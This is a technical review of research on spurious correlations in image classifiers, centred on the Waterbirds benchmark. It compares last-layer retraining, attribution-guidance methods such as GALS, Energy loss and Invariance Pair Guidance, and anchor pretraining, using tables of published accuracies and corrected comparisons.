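*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports the most direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on composites in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds matched their backgrounds, and another on birds against plain grey. They tested every network on ordinary composites and on the same birds against grey. The grey pictures have no scenery, so they form only two groups, and their worst-group accuracy is the lower of the landbird and waterbird accuracies.

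| Training pictures (bird task) | Worst group, composites | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matched | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matched | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The right-hand column hardly changes. A network trained on Waterbirds-100 recognises birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey, and the three mislabelled species keep accuracy from rising much above 93%. The network can tell the birds apart, but it misclassifies most of one group when there is scenery behind them.

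The network in the bottom row trained without scenery, so it could not have learned from the composites that water goes with waterbirds, yet it still lost 20 points when scenery appeared. Some of the loss probably comes from clutter, meaning unfamiliar texture around the bird that disrupts recognition, though the network may also have learned a little from slivers of original scenery around the cutouts. Its score of 75.2% is close to the 73.8% of the network trained with 95% matching, so a score in the mid-70s does not establish that a network learned the shortcut. The fall from 91.9% to 38.4% as matching rises from 50% to 100% is better evidence, because the amount of clutter stays the same.

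Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, tested a different kind of model. Their model cuts each picture into regions that match words from a fixed list, scores every region for each label, and combines the scores using learned weights. They ran the trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds test pictures in three forms: with all regions, with only the pixels inside those regions, and with only the pixels outside them.

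| Input | Aligned groups | Conflict groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 97.6%, 98.2% | 70.5%, 77.0% | 84.7% |
| Foreground alone | 88.7%, 89.3% | 78.1%, 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Background alone | 90.6%, 97.3% | 30.3%, 34.5% | 61.3% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on the conflict groups by 7 to 8 points and lowered it on the aligned groups by about 9. The average barely changed because the background had helped on the aligned half of the pictures about as much as it had hurt on the conflict half.

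The "foreground" is whatever the model's own preprocessing kept, so it can include some scenery and miss part of a bird. That may be why the background alone scored above 30% on the conflict groups, where a pure background classifier would score 0%. The holes in the background also keep the outline of what was removed, so a duck-shaped hole gives a clue to the type of bird. The test also changes the input format from many separate regions to a single image, so the missing scenery may not explain the whole difference.

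### Why a correct answer on grey can turn wrong

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the raw scores behind the answers. For each test composite $x$ they compared the network's score for a label with its scores for the same bird on grey and for the same scene with no bird. The composite's score was roughly the sum of the other two:

$$z(x)\;\approx\; z(x_{\text{bird}})+z(x_{\text{scene}}).$$

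Suppose a puffin contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a bamboo forest contributes −3. On a plain grey background, the total is +2 and the network is right. In the bamboo forest, the total is −1 and the network is wrong, even though the puffin still contributes +2. On the real test pictures, the bird's contribution tracked the total more closely than the scene's did, which would be surprising if the network mostly ignored birds.

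The sum also shows a weakness of the grey test, which measures whether the bird moves the score in the right direction but not by how much. A puffin that contributes +0.1 and one that contributes +10 both count as correct.

An empty area is not necessarily neutral either. Kirichenko and colleagues make this point with pictures they call Dominoes, in which a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above a harder image, such as a car or a truck. Blacking out the top half removes the digit, but a black square has few white pixels, so it resembles a 1 more than a 0. A network that relies on the digit may therefore still base its answer on the blacked-out half.

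### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to find out whether a network has learned the bird is to keep its features and replace the part that weighs them. Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, does this in four steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, and record the 2,048 feature values that the rest of the network produces for each picture in a small set with equal numbers from all four groups.
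3. Fit a logistic regression from those values to the labels, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
4. Repeat the third step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The penalty matters because the balanced set has only about 500 pictures for 2,048 features. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95 was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

| Where the features came from | Worst group before | Worst group after | Source of balanced pictures |
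|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds-95 | 74.9% | 92.9% | Validation set |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds-95 without its conflict images | 31.9% | 89.9% | Training set |
| ImageNet alone | – | 88.7% | Validation set |
| Waterbirds-95 alone | 6.9% | 53.9% | Validation set |

The second row is the important one for Waterbirds-100. The features came from a network trained on no conflict images, and a new last layer raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. Each balanced subset for that row contained only 224 images, 56 from each group.

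Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns the relevant features well enough even without conflict images, and that the problem is how the last layer weights them. Accepting that conclusion uncritically is risky because the network in the third row, which had never trained on a composite, did almost as well, at 88.7%.

Pretraining had already supplied most of what the new last layer needed. The experiment therefore shows that bird information survives training on pictures in which bird and background always match, but it does not show that the model learned that information from this training.

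The Dominoes results are a similar reason for caution, because a new last layer can sometimes read a cue from the features of a network that was never trained on it. Using features from a network trained only on the top digits, a new last layer classified the bottom digits with 92.5% accuracy. Networks trained on both halves reached about 99%, even when the halves matched perfectly. But when the bottom half held clothing or vehicles and the match was perfect, networks trained on both halves did no better than those trained on the top half alone.

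The claim that the network has not learned the bird is closer to the truth when the network isn't pretrained. The network in the last row of the table learned its features from 4,795 composites alone, and rebalancing raised its worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%.

Retraining also adds information about the task, because half of the balanced pictures are conflict images with bird labels. In the *Automated Background Swapping* experiments described earlier, which left out the conflict images, the same method scored 15.1% on its worst group.

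Training settings can change how much a network uses a cue while barely changing what its features contain. On Waterbirds-95, a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters cut worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%. Retraining only the last layer of each network raised these accuracies to 92.9% and 88.0%, narrowing the gap from 51 points to 5.

### What the new last layer leaves behind

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the procedure on Waterbirds-95 and found a similar gain. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and about 65% of the last layer's weights became zero. But they doubted that the remaining features were free of the misleading cue.

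One experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. Maps of individual features showed that some responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Retraining kept some of these mixed features, and no choice of weights in the last layer can separate a feature's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

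Le and colleagues warn against extending this finding to other datasets and acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. Their main reported gain on the skin photographs also needs careful interpretation, because they define the worst group as the one that scored lowest before retraining. That group's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Benign lesions without a patch then became the lowest-scoring group, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose by 13 points rather than 21.

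*Inference Dynamics* used Waterbirds itself to measure the background's leftover influence. It kept each bird fixed, removed or replaced the background, and compared the network's predictions. Its residual score is the distance between a method's prediction and the prediction without the original background, divided by the same distance for the uncorrected network. Lower values mean less leftover influence.

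| Method | Worst group | Background residual |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Removing the background from the input | 85.7% | 0.36 |
| Evidence Reset (the study's own method) | 93.8% | 0.14 |

Plain training should score exactly 1 by that definition, so the published 0.89 must come from a slightly different calculation. Comparing the figures with one another is safer than reading them as fractions.

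Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points but removed only about a third of the residual. Both can happen because the scores are additive. Once the puffin's contribution outweighs the bamboo's, the answer is right, but the bamboo still shifts the score. A classifier can therefore have high worst-group accuracy and still use the background a good deal.

The study also traced where in the network the background's influence sits. One layer at a time, the researchers replaced the network's responses at the background's positions with those from the run with the altered background. In early layers, this swap undid most of the background's effect on the answer, but in a ResNet-50 it typically stopped working about 61% of the way through the network. By then the responses at the bird's positions must also carry the background's influence, which makes it harder to cleanly separate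 the bird from the background at the last layer. The analysis used only pictures in which changing the background had already shifted the score by a set amount, so it cannot show how often backgrounds matter.

### The same experiment with the question reversed

If networks favoured backgrounds in general, adding a bird to a scene should barely reduce the accuracy of a network trained to name the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on background labels, then testing them on composites and on the same scenes with no bird.

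| Training pictures | Composites: worst group | Composites: mean | Empty scenes: worst group | Empty scenes: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 93.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| 95% matched | 77.4% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| 100% matched | 36.1% | 77.5% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Empty scenes | 91.8% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |

When bird and background matched in 95% of training images, the network classified empty scenes with 93.1% accuracy in its worse class, but adding a bird reduced its worst-group accuracy to 77.4%. The network was using the bird, which was now the wrong cue, even though its training set included 240 conflict images labelled by background. A general preference for backgrounds would not produce this result.

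Average accuracy is also similar on the two tasks. The networks that Le and colleagues trained on Waterbirds-95 for the bird task averaged 91.2% on the test images, the same as the background networks in the table. If the background networks were right on about 99% of aligned images, both sets of networks followed the misleading cue on roughly one conflict image in six. The two sets come from different research groups, so the close agreement is partly luck.

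The network trained on empty scenes lost less than a point when birds appeared, but the network trained on birds against grey lost 20 points when scenery appeared. Even without a learned correlation, scenery seems to interfere with recognising birds more than the reverse. Part of the difference may be because flat grey is less like an ordinary photograph than an empty lake is.

At 95%, the conflict images gave the network evidence about its task, and it still partly followed the bird. At 100%, it had no such evidence, so its low score of 36.1% does not show that it relied on the bird despite being taught otherwise.

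Assuming 99% accuracy on aligned images, as before, a mean of 77.5% implies about 56% on conflict images, so the networks' answers matched the background slightly more often than the bird. Accuracy is much lower in the worst group because the errors were spread unevenly across groups, which fits the bias towards one label inferred earlier from the two published scores. If the same networks produced both scores, a mean of 77.5% is possible only if the bias was towards "water", as it was for Rao and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50s.

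### What decides which cue wins

One influence is the strength of the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues varied it in a set of coloured handwritten digits, using a small network with no pretraining. The network had to name each digit's class, and colour was the misleading cue.

| Strength of the colour correlation | None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, plain training | 94.5% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
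| Worst group, last layer retrained | – | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The network stopped using the digit's shape long before its features lost information about it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar shift in a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50. With background and colour shortcuts, the network relied mostly on the foreground when the correlation between shortcut and label was lower, and increasingly on the shortcut when it was higher.

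A perfect correlation reduced worst-group accuracy to 0% with coloured digits but only to 38.4% with birds, so correlation cannot be the only factor. Colour is much easier to detect than the shape of a digit. Shah and colleagues had reported in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on the simplest cue and ignore a harder one that predicts the label just as well, which they called extreme simplicity bias. The Dominoes experiments reproduced this bias. With perfect matching, the networks followed the top digit and scored 0% on their worst group. With 99% matching, they used the harder image much more.

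*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In experiments that manipulated image backgrounds, the paper found that both properties affect which cue vision models rely on, including models pretrained on ImageNet. In Waterbirds-100, the bird and the background are equally predictive apart from the mislabelled species, so which one a model relies on depends on their availability.

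A small model shows how it could do so. Code bird type $b$ and scenery $s$ as −1 for land and +1 for water, and let the network have one feature for each, of sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its score is

$$w_b\,\alpha\, b + w_s\,\beta\, s .$$

In Waterbirds-100, $b$ and $s$ always equal the label, so each training step raises $w_b$ in proportion to $\alpha$ and $w_s$ in proportion to $\beta$. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $\alpha:\beta$, and their contributions to the score stay in the ratio $\alpha^2:\beta^2$. A scenery feature 1.4 times as large as the bird feature therefore has about twice the influence, even though both predict the label equally well. A real network also changes its features during training, and their sizes vary from picture to picture, so neither cue always has more influence.

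The same model can account for image area. A ResNet averages each feature over the whole picture before its last layer. If a bird covers a quarter of the picture and its feature is as strong at each position as the scenery's, the scenery's feature has three times the average and nine times the influence. Real ResNet-50s split their answers between bird and background far more evenly than that, so their bird features are presumably much stronger at each position than their scenery features.

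Pretraining is a likely source of that strength, since ImageNet contains many kinds of bird. On Waterbirds-95, the same architecture had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% with ImageNet pretraining and 6.9% without it, which is close to the result for a classifier that uses only the background. The popular idea that networks rely on backgrounds more than objects may therefore hold for networks trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap to the small training set. On a much larger collection of celebrity photographs, the gap was only 7 points.

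These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions. Blurring the scenery makes it harder to read without changing its area, so a large shift towards the bird would suggest that readability matters more than area. Shrinking the bird is a less clean test because a smaller bird also shows less plumage. To test pretraining, one could pretrain identical networks on scene photographs instead of ImageNet. Their answers to conflict images should move sharply towards the background if the pretrained features decide the outcome, but change little if only area matters.

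Freezing the pretrained layers would separate the features a network starts with from those it learns on the composites. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trains DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, on images where bird type and background always match, with its main layers either frozen or trainable.

Any of these comparisons should count how many predictions on conflict images match the bird and how many match the background, because worst-group accuracy also reflects a network's bias towards one label. Retraining each network's last layer twice on the same balanced images, once with bird labels and once with background labels, would then show whether a cue that lost influence was still available in the features.

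## Telling the classifier which cue to use, tested in both directions

In Waterbirds-100, the bird and the background match the training labels equally well, but a researcher can separately specify that the classifier should use the bird. Several guidance methods do this, and most of them raise accuracy on the bird task. That gain doesn't prove that the guidance worked, because the bird is usually a compact object near the middle of the picture. A method that biased the network toward central objects would raise accuracy even if its guidance had no effect.

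### The background task as a control

A training method that makes networks favour central objects might raise the share of conflict images that receive the bird's label from 40% to 60%. Accuracy on these images would then rise by 20 points on the bird task and fall by 20 points on the background task, where every answer that matches the bird is wrong. Guidance that works should improve accuracy on both tasks, because it moves answers towards the bird on the bird task and towards the background on the background task.

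This suggests a simple measure. Let $C_{\text{bird}}$ be the share of conflict images that get the bird's label from networks guided towards the bird, and $C_{\text{scene}}$ the same share for networks guided towards the background. The difference $C_{\text{bird}}-C_{\text{scene}}$ is zero for the central-object method and 100 points for perfect guidance. When a paper publishes only the average accuracy on each task, the difference is still at least

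$$2\,\bigl(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bird}}+\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{background}}-150\%\bigr),$$

because accuracy on aligned images cannot exceed 100%. The papers discussed below don't report this difference, but it follows from their published accuracies.

Worst-group accuracy is a poorer guide, since a method can raise it on both tasks just by correcting a bias towards one label. But the difference can also come from choosing networks on validation pictures labelled for each task, so a fair comparison uses unguided networks chosen in the same way.

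### GALS: turning a phrase into a heat map

Petryk and colleagues call their method GALS, short for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. The researcher supplies a few phrases that describe the task, and CLIP locates what they describe in each training picture. It works as follows:

1. Write the prompts. For birds they are "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". For backgrounds there are six, which combine the same two openings with "a nature scene", "an outdoor scene" and "a landscape".
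2. For each training picture and prompt, use Grad-CAM to map which regions make CLIP's image and text representations more similar.
3. Combine the maps, by averaging them for birds or by taking the highest value at each pixel for backgrounds, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.
4. Train a ResNet-50 with a penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the highlighted regions.

With $A_i$ as the finished map for picture $X_i$, the loss over a batch of $m$ pictures is

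$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\cdot\log \hat y_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $dy/dX_i$ is the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A bamboo pixel with a map value of 0.1 gets 90% of the full penalty, while a pixel on the puffin's beak with a value of 1 gets none. The maps therefore limit which parts of the image the network uses, but it still has to learn which features of the bird matter. CLIP is not used after training.

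A network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to every pixel, without shifting its reliance from the background to the bird. The classification loss limits this because the network still has to separate the two classes.

| GALS on Waterbirds-100 | Bird task: worst group | Bird task: average | Background task: worst group | Background task: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.71 ± 3.92% | 79.72 ± 1.60% | 80.22% | 88.97% |
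| Gain over plain training | 22.40 points | 9.89 points | 7.32 points | 2.22 points |

The paper gives the background results only as gains over a baseline of 72.90% for the worst group and 86.75% on average. Each accuracy in the table is the baseline plus the reported gain.

GALS helps in both directions, so it does more than favour central objects. Networks guided by "bird" gave the bird's label to at least 59% of conflict images, while those guided by "landscape" and similar phrases did so for at most 22%. These shares count the two conflict groups equally. They differ by at least 37 points, which follows from the two averages adding up to 168.7%.

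The phrases may not explain all of this. The unguided baselines for the two tasks already differ by at least 13 points, probably because of how Petryk and colleagues chose which networks to keep. The guided networks also trained at half the baselines' learning rate for the pretrained layers and a tenth of it for the final layer. A run with those rates and no penalty would isolate the effect of the maps.

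The smaller gain on backgrounds has several possible causes. A baseline of 72.90% leaves less room for improvement than one of 34.31%. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was also ten times smaller. Finally, the penalty covers less of the picture because taking the highest value from six maps produces a broader map than averaging them would.

Petryk and colleagues used the pointing game, the heat-map check described earlier, to test which parts of a picture the guided networks rely on. It counts a hit when a map's highest point falls inside the bird's outline. The maps came from RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the network's score changes. GALS never trains on RISE maps, so a better pointing-game score doesn't simply result from optimising the maps being tested.

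On Waterbirds-100, the guided networks scored a hit on 59.27% of pictures, nearly 13 points above the best unguided network. On Waterbirds-95 they scored 69.38%, a lead of more than 9 points. The guidance therefore changed the networks' focus as well as their answers, though the highest point still missed the bird in about 41% of Waterbirds-100 pictures. The published pointing game covers only the bird task. In a background version, a hit would mean that the highest point lies outside the bird, and plain training would already score about 54%.

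When CLIP fails to find the bird, the guided classifier often focuses on the wrong region too. The method can also only separate cues that occupy different pixels, as the bird and background do.

### The Energy loss: boxes on 1% of the pictures

Rao and colleagues used human-annotated bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the bird, for a random 1% of the training pictures, or about 48. They used only the labels for the rest.

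Their Energy loss depends on what fraction of the attribution map falls in the right place. Let $A^+$ be the positive part of the map, meaning the evidence for the correct label, and let $M$ be 1 where the evidence should lie and 0 elsewhere. The total loss for an annotated picture is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{u,v} M(u,v)\,A^+(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} A^+(u,v)}.$$

The loss falls as the fraction of positive evidence in the right region rises. Making the whole map fainter leaves this fraction unchanged, so, unlike in GALS, it doesn't lower the loss.

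For the bird task, $M$ marks the inside of the box, and for the background task it marks the outside. The background mask is more precise because the area outside the box contains no bird, while a rectangle around a gull includes some sky or forest at its corners. A network guided towards the bird can therefore still use some scenery without penalty.

For comparison, Rao and colleagues also tried an L1 loss, which penalises the difference between the map and the mask at every position. This pushes the map to fill the marked region evenly, including the corners of the box. They applied each loss to a map over the input pixels or to a map over the last convolutional layer, in the same three kinds of ResNet-50 whose unguided scores appeared earlier. Each result is the average of four runs, from two random seeds and two choices of annotated pictures.

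In the table, the change in brackets compares overall accuracy with the same kind of network trained without guidance.

| Network, layer and loss | Birds: landbird on water | Birds: waterbird on land | Birds: overall | Backgrounds: landbird on water | Backgrounds: waterbird on land | Backgrounds: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input, Energy | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% (+2.5) | 70.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% (+3.5) |
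| B-cos, input, L1 | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% (+0.8) | 67.7% | 58.8% | 82.2% (+2.1) |
| B-cos, final, Energy | 41.0% | 53.1% | 71.1% (+2.4) | 70.1% | 60.2% | 83.2% (+3.1) |
| B-cos, final, L1 | 34.3% | 49.4% | 68.2% (−0.5) | 69.8% | 56.3% | 82.8% (+2.7) |
| X-DNN, input, Energy | 47.0% | 49.2% | 73.1% (+4.0) | 67.6% | 63.9% | 82.6% (+3.0) |
| X-DNN, input, L1 | 40.4% | 41.8% | 69.6% (+0.5) | 59.1% | 63.6% | 79.3% (−0.3) |
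| X-DNN, final, Energy | 42.5% | 54.2% | 71.9% (+2.8) | 65.3% | 62.3% | 81.5% (+1.9) |
| X-DNN, final, L1 | 45.1% | 42.8% | 71.7% (+2.6) | 62.9% | 59.8% | 80.4% (+0.8) |
| Ordinary, input, Energy | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% (+0.4) | 50.7% | 52.4% | 75.1% (−3.0) |
| Ordinary, input, L1 | 46.1% | 51.1% | 73.1% (+2.3) | 48.0% | 49.7% | 73.7% (−4.4) |
| Ordinary, final, Energy | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% (+7.3) | 59.4% | 56.5% | 78.9% (+0.8) |
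| Ordinary, final, L1 | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% (+7.0) | 56.3% | 51.6% | 77.1% (−1.0) |

Overall accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons. With the Energy loss, the B-cos and X-DNN networks improved on both tasks at both layers. The gains were small, but Rao and colleagues chose networks using a validation set without conflict images, so the boxes were the only source of information about the task.

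The ordinary network guided at the input layer fails the control. Its bird-task accuracy rose slightly with both losses, which would have looked like a modest success without the background task. There, overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.1% with the Energy loss and to 73.7% with L1. Across the four runs, these falls are about two and three times their standard errors, respectively.

Weighting the two conflict groups by size gives the share of conflict images that received the bird's label:

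| Energy loss | No guidance | Guided towards the bird | Guided towards the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 38.6% | 43.9% | 31.4% |
| X-DNN, input | 39.5% | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary, final | 42.7% | 57.1% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary, input | 42.7% | 43.6% | 48.9% |

In the last row, guidance towards the background made the network use the bird more, and did so by more than guidance towards the bird. L1 guidance at the same layer has the same fault, with 47.2% when guided towards the bird and 51.6% towards the background. The extra loss changed the network, but not according to the region it marked. A likely reason is that an ordinary network's pixel-level maps are very noisy. Rao and colleagues found that guidance barely improved such maps on other photographs, and suggested that the noise makes them hard to optimise.

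The third row has the largest gain on birds, but only part of it seems to come from the boxes. Guidance towards the bird raised the share by 14 points, while guidance towards the background lowered it by less than 2. The midpoint of the two guided figures is 49%, about 6 points above the unguided network's figure. This training therefore seems to favour the bird somewhat, whichever region the mask marks. The B-cos and X-DNN midpoints are within a point of their unguided figures.

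On birds, this ordinary network also does almost as well as GALS. Its lowest-scoring group reaches 56.1%, against 56.7% for GALS, and it uses about 48 boxes instead of a heat map for every picture. On backgrounds, its lowest-scoring group reaches 56.5%, far below 80.2% for GALS, although the GALS baseline was already much higher.

### Invariance Pair Guidance: changing only the misleading cue

Surner and colleagues' method, Invariance Pair Guidance, uses pairs of pictures that share the correct label but differ in the misleading cue. It gives the network no information about location. For the bird task, a pair might show the same puffin in front of a lake and in front of bamboo. For the background task, the scene stays the same and the type of bird changes. The main experiments used 124 pairs, equal to 2.6% of the training set.

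The method compares the reasons for the network's two answers, not just the answers. If $z_d$ is the value of feature $d$ before the last layer and $W_{c,d}$ its weight for label $c$, the product $z_d W_{c,d}$ is that feature's contribution to the label's score. All these products together form a table $R$, which the paper calls the rationale. For a batch of $N$ pairs with tables $R_i$ and $R_i'$, the main part of the corrective loss is

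$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert R_i-R_i'\rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The network could make this zero by producing the same table for every picture. A second term prevents that by adding a penalty when pictures with different labels have tables closer together than a set margin.

Each round of training then has two updates:

1. Adjust the network to reduce the corrective loss. Call the gradient for this update $g_C$.
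2. Adjust it again to reduce the ordinary classification loss, after limiting the size of that gradient. If the share of pairs with two different answers is at least a threshold $\tau$, rescale the classification gradient to $\alpha$ times the length of $g_C$. Otherwise, cap it at about twice the length of $g_C$.

The threshold is meant to relax the correction once the network mostly ignores the misleading cue. But on the bird task, Surner and colleagues set $\tau=0$. The share of disagreeing pairs is always at least zero, so the correction never relaxed. With $\alpha=0.1$, the classification gradient was always a tenth as long as the corrective one. On the background task, they used $\tau=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so the threshold could have an effect there.

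| Waterbirds-100 | Bird task: average | Bird task: worst group | Background task: average | Background task: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 89.5 ± 1.1% | 86.3 ± 1.9% | 93.0 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 1.7% |
| Gain over plain training | 20.2 points | 48.4 points | 9.7 points | 24.0 points |

These are the highest scores of the three methods on both tasks. The averages add up to 182.5%, so the two sets of networks differ by at least 65 points in how often they label conflict images by the bird. For the unguided baselines, this difference is at least 5 points.

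The method depends heavily on rescaling the gradients. When Surner and colleagues applied the classification loss and the pair-matching loss without rescaling, worst-group accuracy on birds was 33.1%, no better than plain training, evidently because the classification loss can overwhelm the pair-matching loss. The number of pairs matters much less. Accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. The main version takes about three times as long to train as plain training, but using a quarter as many pairs in each batch cuts that to about one and a half times with no loss of accuracy.

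The pairs also give the network examples of the bird and background combinations missing from the main training set. Every pair for the bird task contains a conflict image, such as the puffin in the bamboo, and the second term of the corrective loss uses its bird label. The 124 pairs therefore add about half as many conflict images as the 240 in Waterbirds-95. Surner and colleagues describe the network as extrapolating to groups with no examples in the training set, but this is true only of the main training set, without the pairs. The paired conflict images are also more informative than the same number of unrelated ones, because each comes with an aligned image of the same bird.

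Validation may have helped too. The team searched 100 combinations of settings for each dataset using the balanced validation set.

### A corrected comparison

The paper on Invariance Pair Guidance gives its lead over GALS on the background task as 13.8 points. That figure is too high because, as noted earlier, the paper's results table credits GALS with the plain baseline's scores. The scores GALS actually reached cut the worst-group lead by more than half:

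| Background task | GALS as listed | GALS from its own paper | Lead as listed | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 72.9% | 80.2% | 13.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Average | 86.8% | 89.0% | 6.2 points | 4.0 points |

The GALS paper reports its gains in percentage points, though it writes them with percent signs. Elsewhere it gives the increase from 41.56% to 56.71% as "15.15%", which is the difference between the two figures rather than the relative improvement.

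The bird-task entries for GALS are correct, and the pairs still lead there by 29.6 points. The error hides the fact that the pairs' advantage is very large when the network has to use the bird but moderate when it has to use the background.

The same table's entries for the Energy loss are accurate but can confuse readers who compare them with the original. For B-cos networks on birds, Surner and colleagues list 41.0%, the lowest of the four groups, while Rao and colleagues' main results list 56.1% for their fixed "worst" group. The two figures also come from networks guided at different layers.

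### Methods tested only on birds

Other methods have results on the bird task but none on the background task, so a preference for compact objects could explain some of their gains.

Yang's method, Right for the Right Regions or R4RR, starts from the same idea as GALS but uses more detailed maps. A system called WeCLIP+ combines CLIP with a second pretrained vision model to outline whatever matches a list of class names, as distinct from a list of common backgrounds. R4RR then compares this teacher map with the classifier's own class activation map instead of its input gradients. It turns each map into a set of proportions that add up to one over a coarse grid, $P$ for the teacher and $Q$ for the classifier, and adds the penalty

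$$\lambda\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log\frac{P(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}.$$

The penalty is large where the teacher map has weight and the classifier's map has little. Yang adds it only after a period of ordinary training, because the two goals can interfere with each other early in training. When choosing which version of the network to keep, Yang considers only those trained with the penalty.

The guidance is less strict than it first appears because R4RR rescales the classifier's map to run from 0 to 1 and applies an exponential before calculating $Q$. No position can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of any other. On a seven-by-seven grid where the bird fills 12 of the 49 cells, the classifier can place at most 47% of its weight on the bird, even if the teacher map places all of its weight there. The penalty can never reach zero for such a picture, so it keeps pushing the classifier towards the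 bird throughout training.

Yang reports that R4RR produces more robust classifiers than plain training and GALS across three benchmarks, including Waterbirds. A researcher could test R4RR in reverse with few changes, by making the scenery terms the target and treating the birds as background.

Self-supervised masking uses no guidance at all. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) add small networks that keep the classifier's internal features at some positions and set the rest to zero. The classifier then predicts from what remains. On Waterbirds, an extra loss gradually reduces the share of positions kept from 100% to a target of 35% or 25%. The researchers conjecture that a network limited to fewer features will keep those that generalise best, and they report better accuracy on pictures that break the training pattern.

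That conjecture faces a problem on Waterbirds-100, because the two tasks have identical training labels. The masks learn only from the classification loss, so masking with the same settings produces the same network for both tasks, and any gain on conflict images in one task is a loss in the other. A limit of 25% or 35% may well favour birds, which are compact, over scenery, which is spread out. That would make masking a real example of the central-object method imagined earlier.

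In distillation, the information about which cue to use comes from another network. *Good Teachers Explain* trains a student network to match a teacher's explanations as well as its outputs. On Waterbirds-100, the student can learn from the teacher's explanation maps that the bird matters, if the teacher already uses it. The teacher's scores may also carry some of this information, because a teacher that uses the bird will be less confident when the bird is hard to see, even in front of an obvious lake. The outcome depends on how the teacher came to prefer one cue, and a teacher that relied on the background would teach the student to prefer the background.

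### Over 90% on birds, at the cost of the scenery

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports the highest bird-task scores of any method here. Its technique, background-invariant anchor pretraining, changes the image encoder of CLIP or of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, before the encoder is used on Waterbirds. It has three stages:

1. Cut out each bird, paste it onto ten random scenes, and average the original encoder's outputs for the ten pictures. The bird is the same each time and the scenes vary, so the average, called an anchor, mostly reflects the bird.
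2. Paste the bird onto further random scenes and train the encoder to give each new picture an output close to the bird's anchor.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on Waterbirds-100.

| Bird task, worst group | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder with a linear layer | 24.5 ± 0.9% | 21.9 ± 1.2% |
| Same composites, ordinary classification loss | 71.4 ± 6.9% | 76.8 ± 1.2% |
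| Anchor pretraining | 91.8 ± 0.9% | 92.7 ± 0.8% |

The middle row is a control. Its encoders were trained on images of the same birds against the same kinds of random scenes, but they learned to classify the birds as landbirds or waterbirds instead of matching anchors. Most of the improvement came from the composites alone, and the anchors added another 16 to 20 points. The gain from the anchors depends on the starting encoder. With OpenAI's CLIP weights, the ordinary loss already reached 87.4%, and the anchors raised that to only 91.1%.

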